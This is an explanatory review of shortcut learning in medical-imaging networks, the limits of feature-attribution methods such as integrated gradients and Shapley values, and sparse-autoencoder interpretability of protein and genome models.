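Some of the signal seems to come from the imaging. To test whether shades of grey could reveal race without any anatomy, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each X-ray to a count of how many pixels had each shade, which discards the pixels' positions. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that race was still predictable from these counts. They also report that Lotter (2024) found technical settings to be major contributors to the signal, including the view (the direction from which the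 X-rays pass through the chest).

Gichoya and colleagues had argued against this kind of explanation because their networks worked on images from other hospitals, even when all the training images came from one machine. But staff can use one machine in different ways. Suppose hospitals across a country X-ray their sickest patients in bed and the others standing up, and one group of patients tends to arrive sicker. The X-ray view would then help predict group membership at every hospital, including those with only one machine.

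Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove the signal. They trained networks to diagnose chest disease, then measured how well a simple classifier could recover race from the networks' internal activity. They used only frontal views, following Lotter's findings. On X-rays from another hospital, the results were:

| Preparation of the image | Race AUC | Diagnosis AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 |
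| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Everything outside the lungs blanked out | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping removed a little of the racial information and barely worsened diagnosis. But neither method changed race prediction much on X-rays from the training hospital. These scores are far below 0.97 partly because the networks had learned to diagnose disease rather than predict race.

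A network that can predict race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes 2024 research in which the models that best predicted demographic traits also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups, which suggests that they use those traits. However, Sutariya and Petersen report that Glocker and colleagues found about as much racial information in disease models as in a network trained on ordinary photographs. This suggests that training on disease adds little or no reliance on race.

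### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt these systems in the same way. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

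The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of disease. They checked this because X-rays in scientific papers may show unusually clear signs, while some of the infected patients in Spain may have had no visible signs.

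Attention maps highlighted the edges of the images and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these letters between the X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, few or none had as large an effect. The test used only one pair of X-rays, but it shows directly that the letters changed the network's output, which an attention map does not.

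The networks may also have learned some real signs. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another program to make healthy X-rays look infected, it clouded the lungs, as the disease does, but it also often changed the letters. They conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance.

Collecting both groups of patients from one region did not solve the problem. Networks trained on the Spanish images did well on new images from the same archives but badly on images from the first networks' sources. The Spanish images still came from two archives compiled at different times, one of infected patients and one of other patients.

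Later work supports the emphasis on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each test for one kind of shortcut, and found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular open collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found a lack of models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason for that lack.

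### Knees, beans and beer

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) tried to predict patients' dietary habits from knee X-rays, which should not reveal them. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project, according to Medical Economics. ZME Science reports that their networks predicted whether patients avoided refried beans with 63% accuracy, and whether they avoided beer with 73%. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided each, but Hill and colleagues say the results were not due to "mere chance". Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* also quotes them denying that the models found "a hidden truth about beans or beer" in people's knees.

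The networks probably make these predictions indirectly. The project collected X-rays at several clinics, and Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between clinics. If people near one clinic eat more beans, a network can predict bean consumption by recognising the clinic. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

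The prediction could still depend partly on the body. For example, men and women might differ in how much beer they drink, and their knees differ in size. The prediction would then depend on a real property of the knee, but only because that property indicates the patient's sex. The bean and beer results therefore show that a dataset contains indirect routes to a prediction, but not that all of them involve the clinic.

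The attention maps did not show that anything was wrong. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) notes that the bean predictions also came with maps, which it calls spurious. A map can make a prediction look as if it has an anatomical basis even when the target is absurd.

### Telling a bodily signal from a shortcut

Each of the available checks exposes some shortcuts and misses others:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
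|---|---|---|
| Test on data from new sites | Marks peculiar to one hospital or collection | Shortcuts that many hospitals share |
| Match how the images were taken | Differences in machine, settings or position | Differences that nobody recorded |
| Remove parts of the image | Local marks, such as letters | Signals spread over the whole image |
| Predict something absurd | Indirect routes in the dataset | Which route a given model uses |
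| Edit one suspected feature | Whether the network relies on it | Features that nobody suspects |

The most common test is to try a model at new sites, but a model can pass it and still rely on a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) gives the example of networks that detect a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Because such drains are so widely used, this shortcut could work at almost any hospital, but it would fail for patients not yet diagnosed. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise the view of an X-ray still did so at new hospitals. A COVID-19 detector that relied on the view could therefore pass the test too.

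Failing the test does not prove that a feature is a shortcut either. The retina model did worse at Moorfields mostly on diseased eyes, where a real difference between the sexes might be harder to detect. Researchers need to check whether the new patients differ in a relevant way before concluding that the feature is a shortcut.

Removing part of an image is most informative when that part should contain the evidence for the prediction. If a network can still diagnose lung disease with the lungs blanked out, it must be using something else. The test is less informative for predictions of race or sex, because nobody knows in advance where the signal should be.

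Delavari and colleagues shuffled "male" and "female" at random, which broke every connection between the photographs and the labels, including any through the camera or the clinic. A chance score on the shuffled labels therefore shows that the test is sound, but it cannot reveal a shortcut. An absurd target such as beans can reveal one because it leaves connections through the camera or the clinic in place. If a network predicts a disease from the same X-rays only about as well as it predicts beans, its accuracy is poor evidence that it has found the disease.

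Editing an image comes closest to a controlled experiment, because only one thing changes. Researchers could once do this only with features as easy to move as a printed letter. *RoentMod* (March 2026) describes a model that makes realistic changes to chest X-rays, so researchers can test whether a diagnostic network responds to the disease or to something else. The edits must not change anything else, and a program that adds a tumour might also leave faint traces elsewhere in the image.

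The evidence for a bodily signal is stronger for sex in the retina than for race in X-rays. The retinal signal appears even when all the photographs come from one model of camera, mostly holds up at a new hospital, and has led researchers to anatomical differences that held up in new data. No one has identified a comparable anatomical difference for race, and part of the signal in X-rays depends on how staff take the images. A better test would use X-rays from patients of different races with the same health, position, machine settings and image processing. If networks could still predict race, the case for a bodily difference would be much stronger, though that difference might reflect living conditions as easily as ancestry.

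## Feature attribution and its limits

The attention maps in the medical studies are a form of feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. These parts are raw inputs, such as pixels, letters of DNA or entries on a loan form, whereas features are what the network computes from them. A high score can therefore show where the network detected a feature, but not what that feature is, so Delavari and colleagues had to guess what the highlighted areas meant and then measure 14 candidates.

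### Calculating the scores

The simplest score is the input gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the network's output F would change if input xᵢ increased slightly. It can miss an input that mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

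Their solution, called integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by how far each input moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the path's length, 2, gives 1, the whole rise in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

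The choice of baseline affects the scores. If the baseline is an all-black image, any pure black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its score is zero. The black patches around a panda's eyes would then get no credit, however much the network relied on them.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The inputs join one at a time, and the score of input i is the average change in the output when it joins, over all n! possible orders of the n inputs:

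φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is the set of inputs that joined before i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known.

Attribution methods can disagree even on a tiny function. Suppose the function returns the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit for the output of 1, because that input is the smaller one along the whole straight path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Methods also disagree on larger models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the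 same prediction was below 0.5.

### When two inputs always agree

Shapley values also depend on what it means for an input to be unknown. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates this with a model that receives two inputs, A and B, outputs A and ignores B. Each input is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and in the data B always equals A.

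Suppose A and B are both 1, but only B is known. One way to fill in A is to draw it from all the data, ignoring its link with B, which gives an average output of 0.5. The other way is to draw it only from cases where B is 1. In those cases A is always 1, so the output is 1. The rest of the calculation follows:

| | Link ignored | Link kept |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
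| Output with A known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with B known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for A** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score for B** | **0** | **0.25** |

If the calculation keeps the link between A and B, whichever input is added first raises the output from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so they share the credit equally. If it ignores the link, A gets all the credit, because the model never uses B. These scores describe the model, while the equal scores describe the data, in which B is as informative as A.

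Janzing and colleagues argue for ignoring the links between inputs, because the aim is to learn what would happen to the output if someone changed one input to the program. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a diabetes model that used only three of ten measurements. Scores that accounted for the links were nonzero for all seven unused measurements, including the patient's sex, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model used sex.

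Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each version suits a different purpose. In a loan model, they replaced each applicant's highest-scoring entries with the average values. This lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the scores ignored the links between entries, because those scores picked out the entries the model used.

Their other case was closer to scientific discovery. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tends to rely on one gene from a correlated group and make little use of the others, so it can easily rely on the wrong one. Scores that preserved the correlations between genes spread credit over the whole group and ranked more of the 40 genes near the top.

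Both versions have drawbacks. Ignoring the link between A and B means running the model on A = 1 and B = 0, a combination that never occurs in the data. Keeping the link requires a good model of how all the inputs depend on one another, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out.

The choice of attribution method matters especially for non-human features. Suppose a network relies on a faint pattern that usually occurs with a visible one. Scores that reflect correlations in the data will give some of the credit to the visible pattern, so the explanation will look sensible even though the network ignores that pattern.

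### Faithful or readable

A faithful explanation accurately describes what the network computes, whether or not people find it meaningful. Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people if the network relies on non-robust features. They object to techniques that make explanations look more natural, because these hide patterns the network uses. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, note that judging attribution maps by their appearance has led to methods that produce striking pictures that do not depend on the network's behaviour.

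In an ordinary image network, a map of the gradient often looks like scattered noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up much better with what people see in the picture.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for their model with two bell-shaped clouds, where the robust classifier's gradient can align more closely with the line between the two class averages. In the earlier example with two measurements, robust training reduces the angle between the gradient and that line only modestly, from about 84 degrees to about 77.

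Srinivas and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Some small changes to a photograph produce another realistic image, but most just add noise. A very small change u alters the network's output by about ∇F · u. If the network barely responds to unrealistic changes, its gradient has almost no component in those directions, and what remains looks like part of a realistic image. They prove that the two properties are equivalent for very small random noise. They also prove that the best possible classifier would have gradients confined to the parts of the image that carry information about the class, such as a bird but not the branch behind it.

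The gradients were most readable at an intermediate level of robustness, and networks trained to be excessively robust lost both accuracy and readability. Srinivas and colleagues measured readability by comparing the networks' gradients with those of an image-generating model, so they did not directly test whether people could interpret them.

Making gradients readable can reduce accuracy even before that point. In the experiments described earlier, adversarial training lowered accuracy by more than 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 12 on tissue slides. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as the attacks used in training became stronger, although adversarial training could raise accuracy with few training images.

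There may also be a privacy risk. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a network's gradients to reconstruct the kind of images it learned from. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes evidence that these attacks work better when the gradients align more closely with natural images. In adversarially trained face-recognition networks, the gradients traced people's eyes, noses and mouths.

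Readable gradients also don't mean that a network processes images as people do. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in natural photographs with those in the images that a network assigns to one class. Even in the most robust networks, the match was only slightly better than chance.

Readable gradients therefore do not refute the claim of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training produces a different network that relies less on non-robust features, so its readable map does not show how the original network worked. This is a serious drawback for science because if the original network's extra accuracy on tissue slides came from a real but fragile sign of disease, the readable network may have discarded a sign that a pathologist would want to know about.

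But the claim is too strong if it means that nobody could ever understand a non-robust feature. A gradient map shows a pattern in its original place and form. People might understand the same pattern if someone enlarged it, measured it or taught them what to look for, and the description would still be faithful. The conflict between faithfulness and understandability is much clearer for pictures that people must understand at a glance than for explanations in general.

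### One calculation with two names

Another way to explain a decision is to describe a small change that would have reversed it. Someone refused a loan might learn that the bank's program would have approved it if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. This is called a counterfactual explanation. To find one, a program looks for the input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

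where x is the original input, y′ is a different answer from the one it received, and d measures the size of the change. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that adversarial examples solve the same problem. It is odd that one calculation should produce both helpful explanations and baffling errors.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, knew that these overlap with adversarial examples. One of the two reasons they gave for the difference was that adversarial examples use the wrong measure of distance, which favours tiny changes to many inputs over larger changes to a few. Browne and Swift reply that attackers can often fool a network by changing a single pixel. Such a change is easy to see and affects only one pixel, but it doesn't explain the network's decision.

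The other reason was that adversarial images are not "possible worlds", since they would not occur naturally. Browne and Swift answer that people constantly encounter manipulated images, and that adversarial images can still fool a network after someone prints and photographs them.

Browne and Swift's own explanation is that the inputs differ in meaning. Income means something to the applicant, unlike the brightness of a single pixel. The things people care about in a picture, such as wheels or windows, are spread over many pixels, and their positions vary. A useful counterfactual for an image would therefore have to refer to something inside the network. For instance, it might be that the network would have classified the image as "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. Browne and Swift doubted that researchers could reliably find such neurons,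 since some respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to find more meaningful units.

This account explains a good deal, but meaningful inputs are not strictly necessary. Tsipras and colleagues found that changing an image to switch a robust network's classification makes the image visibly and cleanly turn into the other class. The inputs are still pixels, and the changes make sense because of what the network computes from them.

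A loan decision also differs from image classification because, as Browne and Swift observe, a loan application has no correct answer independent of the bank's decision. A classifier that mislabels an adversarial image of a panda is wrong because the picture still shows a panda. If an extra £10 of income changed a loan program's decision from refusal to approval, the applicant would probably accept this as an explanation, although the model might be as fragile as an image classifier.

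### The same score for opposite behaviour

Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input x and the baseline x′. In a model with only one input, that input's score must equal the whole difference. If the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at x, the score is 1 whether the output is rising or falling at x, so you can't tell from a positive score whether increasing the input further would raise the output.

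*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any complete and linear attribution method, a flexible enough class of models contains one with any given combination of behaviour near an input x and attribution score. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. This more general result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular implementation of Shapley values. "Linear" means that if a model just adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends only on its own effect.

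Suppose someone uses only the score to decide whether an input affects the output nearby. Sensitivity is the share of real effects they detect, and specificity is the share of cases without an effect that they correctly dismiss. In the worst case over the whole class of models,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether raising an input would raise or lower the output.

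The theorem shows that a score guarantees nothing about local behaviour unless the user knows more about the model. It does not show that every map is wrong, and trained networks might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For random curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the other settings they chose, the score had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

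They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on tables, perhaps because the networks had learned simpler functions there. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image tests covered only individual pixels, so a map might still correctly pick out a whole region.

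Sometimes scoring a region may be the only option. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs separately can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that scoring the group as a unit can avoid the problem.

A plain gradient does work for a small enough change, since that is what it measures. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the input many times and recording what the network does. If the output cannot change too abruptly, n random trials on a single input detect an effect with probability

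1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never give a false alarm. Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range over which the input varies, and L limits how steeply the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials are enough for a 92% chance. The cost rises exponentially with the number of inputs, and ten pixels of a watermark would need about 20,000 trials.

It is much cheaper to test one definite suspicion, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the letters on two chest X-rays.

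### Reading DNA

Biologists train networks to predict from a DNA sequence which stretches will be active in a cell. They then use attribution to look for motifs, short runs of letters where the proteins that control genes bind. A single letter, like a single pixel, means little on its own, but biologists already know many motifs and can recognise them on an attribution map.

These maps often contain high scores at seemingly random letters. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) traced some of this noise to the way programs represent DNA. Each position has four numbers, one for each of A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, so the four always add up to 1.

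Now add the following term to a network's output, for any constant c:

c · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

The term is zero for every real DNA sequence, so adding it doesn't change the network's predictions, but it raises all four gradients at that position by c. Training uses only real sequences, so it cannot determine c, which may vary arbitrarily from one position to the next.

The correction subtracts the average of the four gradients at each position. If the gradients are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, their average is 0.6 and the corrected values are 0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and 0. This removes any constant added to all four and leaves the part of the gradient that differs between letters.

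This is a simple case of the problem that Srinivas and colleagues studied, in which part of the gradient points away from realistic inputs. It is easy to correct in DNA because the four numbers must add up to 1, but nobody can write down a comparable rule for realistic photographs.

The correction does not remove errors that come from the laboratory. To find out which stretches of DNA are open to proteins, researchers add an enzyme that cuts or tags the DNA wherever it can reach, then count the cuts or tags at each position. The enzyme also acts on some sequences more readily than others. A network trained to predict the counts will learn this bias, and a faithful map will highlight the favoured sequences alongside the motifs. The bias is an artefact of the enzyme's contact with the DNA and plays no part in how the cell controls its genes.

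Pampari and colleagues (2025) designed ChromBPNet to separate the two:

1. They train a small network on background stretches of DNA, where the pattern of cuts mostly reflects the enzyme's preference.
2. They fix that network's weights and train a second network alongside it on open stretches, so that the two together must predict the counts. The second network mainly learns what the first cannot explain.
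3. They remove the first network, and calculate both predictions and attribution scores from the second one alone.

The resulting maps show the motifs much more clearly. They can still be faithful to the network because the method changes what the network computes, rather than tidying up the maps afterward.

But the method works only because researchers knew about the enzyme's preference and had data that reflected little else. If the background stretches also contained working motifs, the first network could learn them, and the third step would then remove real biological signal. The racial signal in chest X-rays would be harder to correct this way because nobody knows all the ways imaging contributes to it.

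### From a map to an experiment

Suppose an attribution map from ChromBPNet shows high scores for seven neighbouring DNA letters. A biologist can test the map by replacing those letters and running the network again. If the prediction changes as expected, the network relies on them in that sequence. But the same letters might have no effect elsewhere in the genome, and the map does not show whether the network responds to them alone or only when another motif is nearby.

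Even if attribution correctly identifies the motifs a network relies on, the cell may not rely on them. When two motifs usually occur together but only one attracts a protein, the network could have learned either. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model does not by itself reveal how the phenomenon works.

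To answer that question, the biologist has to change the letters in living cells and measure whether the DNA still opens. A good map makes this practical by narrowing thousands of letters to a few worth changing. Attribution similarly helped mathematicians working on knots decide which quantities to study.

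## Features extracted from inside scientific models

An attribution map shows which letters of a protein or DNA sequence affected a network's answer, but people still have to guess what the network detected there. Sparse autoencoders address this by splitting the network's internal activity into separate features that researchers can study one at a time. Biologists have used them on models of proteins, antibodies and genomes. The features they have named mostly match known biology, but most features remain unnamed. Some of the unnamed features may be non-human, and others may be artifacts of the method.

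### Training the autoencoder

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model. Such a model learns from millions of protein sequences by predicting amino acids that the training program has hidden. Each of its six layers represents every amino acid as a list of 320 numbers, x. An autoencoder converts this list into activity levels for the items in its dictionary:

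z = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the list by adding up the items' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to lower the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt list, and the second penalizes activity. Simon and Zou's dictionary had 10,240 items, 32 for every neuron. Without the penalty, an autoencoder of that size could copy the list exactly and reveal nothing about it.

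The penalty on activity, λ, affects which features appear. Suppose two items can rebuild a list with a squared error of 0.5, five other items can rebuild it with an error of 0.1, and every item used has an activity of 1. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.6, so training favours the five items. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.9 and 1.1, so training favours the two.

TopK autoencoders keep only the k most active features instead of using a sparsity penalty. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained them on a larger version of ESM-2. When they lowered k or enlarged the dictionary, more of the features were specific to a single protein family.

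Researchers usually call the items "features", whether or not the network uses them.

### Matching features to known biology

Simon and Zou compared their features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that marks binding sites, functional regions and other known parts of proteins. They scored each pair of feature and concept by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the feature's active positions that lie inside a marked region, and R is the share of marked regions where the feature is active at least once. A feature matched a concept if F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins.

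This measure is lenient because R counts regions, not amino acids. One feature was active at only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its R is 1, but would be 0.011 if R counted amino acids. A match therefore means that a feature is active mostly inside regions of a certain kind, not that it represents the whole region or what the region does.

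| | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Features after shuffling ESM-2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Matches in the best layer | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

The rise from 46 neurons to 2,548 features partly reflects the size of the dictionary, which has 32 times as many entries as the layer has neurons. As a share, the rise is from 14% of neurons to 25% of features. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is more informative, though a larger dictionary also has more chances to match a concept.

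The last column is a control, ESM-2 with its weights shuffled to destroy what it learned. No feature in the shuffled model matched any of the concepts, so the matches depend on learning. But hundreds of its features still tracked particular types of amino acid. An autoencoder can therefore extract tidy features from a network that has learned nothing, because those features are already in the input.

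### Features without a label

Across all layers, Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, to describe the others. For each of 1,200 features, they gave it information about proteins on which the feature was strongly, weakly or not at all active. Claude wrote a description, then used it to predict the feature's activity on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.72, and the descriptions' accuracy depended little on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot concepts.

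A missing label is weak evidence that a feature is non-human. One feature detects a type of helix that has a name but no Swiss-Prot label. In other cases, the database was incomplete. For example, a feature that marks a short pattern called a Nudix box was active on a protein with no such label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix box in that protein.

However, Claude predicted only the highest activity in a protein, not where it occurred, so a description that named the right protein family could score well without identifying the pattern inside those proteins.

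Adams and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers to predict a property of a protein from the autoencoder's features, then examined the features that helped most. For a protein's location in the cell, many of these features matched known signals, such as the short sequences that direct proteins into the nucleus. But one feature that helped to predict location in a membrane was active mainly on runs of the amino acid alanine, whose role there is unclear. Adams and colleagues say such features could come from biased data, a flaw in the autoencoder or ESM-2, or an undiscovered biological mechanism.

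Anyone can see and describe a run of alanines, so this is at most a feature that people had not used. Biologists could test whether it matters to the cell by replacing the alanines and checking whether the protein still reaches the membrane. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* offers similar candidates for experiments. In nanobodies, which are small antibodies, the features associated with heat resistance included known stabilisers and amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising.

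### Testing features by intervention

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature's activity and watching the output, which they call steering. A common method adds a multiple α of the feature's direction d to the layer's activity h:

h* = h + α · d

Simon and Zou instead set the activity of chosen features directly. In collagen-like proteins, every third amino acid is glycine, and three of the features tracked this repeat. Raising these features at a single glycine made ESM-2 assign glycine a higher probability three positions later and, to a lesser extent, at subsequent repeats. Features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were changed. The labels therefore correctly described how the model used these features, at least for one simple pattern.

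A feature can also match a concept well even if changing the feature has little effect on the model's output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied p-IgGen, a model that generates antibody sequences one amino acid at a time. Part of each antibody comes from one of several J genes. Features from a TopK sparse autoencoder together identified the gene accurately, and the best individual features were active in the part of the sequence that comes from it. But increasing the activation of features associated with one gene, IGHJ4, did not reliably make p-IgGen produce more antibodies with that gene.

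The J gene's part comes near the end of the antibody's heavy chain. A feature that is active only there may just reflect which J gene the earlier sequence has already made likely. If so, increasing the feature's activation would not make the model more likely to generate that gene.

Haque and colleagues had more success steering with ordered autoencoders, which train the first few dictionary items to rebuild the activity without the rest, so that broad properties come first. Raising item 12 increased the share of antibodies with IGHJ4 (correlation 0.94 with α), and raising item 49 reduced it (−0.98). Both items were active over much of the sequence, in patterns that were harder to interpret. In these tests, the features that were easiest to interpret were not the ones that controlled the output. However, the tests covered only a few features, and the comparison is not quite fair because the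 ordered autoencoders had smaller dictionaries and less training data.

A feature's label can also be more reliable in some organisms than in others. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, reported a feature for prophages, which are viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. In an outside test, *LAMBDA* found that the feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier built on Evo 2. That is impressive for a single feature, but biologists would need to check the feature on each new genome.

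### A claimed discovery about Alzheimer's disease

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a study of Pleiades, a model from Prima Mente that reads fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. One version of the model detects Alzheimer's disease and was trained on samples from 81 people, about half of them patients. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and found that nine features accounted for most of that version's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. This was unexpected, because earlier research had mostly linked the disease to methylation, a chemical mark on DNA.

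Goodfire then built a much simpler model that did not need Pleiades:

1. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates.
2. They resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that were selected in at least 90 of the samples.
3. They tested a model based on these 11 on 25 people from a separate study.

| Information used | AUC | 95% interval |
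|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to show that fragment length works better than methylation. Goodfire also accepts that fragment length may reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease. For instance, the fragments might differ only because clinics handled patients' blood differently from other people's.

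Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, repeats the claim that fragment patterns are a new class of biomarker but reports no independent test of it. No outside team appears to have confirmed the result, although Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way.

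Researchers had also already used fragment length in work on detecting cancer, and the earlier review *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* describes differences in fragmentation between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. Goodfire's description of interpretability as "hypothesis triage" therefore fits this result better than "discovery". The autoencoder singled out a known measurement that deserved more attention, and anyone with suitable blood samples can now test it.

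### Do folding models use inscrutable fingerprints?

Buckner speculated that networks that predict protein folding rely on "interaction fingerprints" that people would find inscrutable. Research on the protein language model ESM-2 is relevant because the structure predictor ESMFold is built on it. Adams and colleagues cite evidence that protein language models store common sequence patterns and the contacts between them, rather than learning the physics of folding.

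When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other across related species. No one could spot these correlations by reading thousands of sequences, but biologists understood the principle behind them and modelled it before deep learning. AlphaFold 2 takes a set of related sequences as input, so it can use the same correlations.

Some ESM-2 features are like fingerprints for a particular protein family. One is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of bacterial enzymes, but barely active on similar structures in other proteins. People can describe where this feature is active, but that does not explain why the helix forms.

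The evidence is inconclusive because most of ESM-2's features are unlabeled and AlphaFold may use different features. Simon and Zou name AlphaFold and ESMFold as the next models to examine.

### Unstable dictionaries and faulty labels

Autoencoder training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same network can produce different dictionaries. A feature that appears in only one run may be an artifact of the method. Haque and colleagues describe TopK features as inconsistent and suggest this as a reason the best gene features in two other antibody models lined up less well with sequence positions. Training several autoencoders and keeping only the features that recur would be a useful check.

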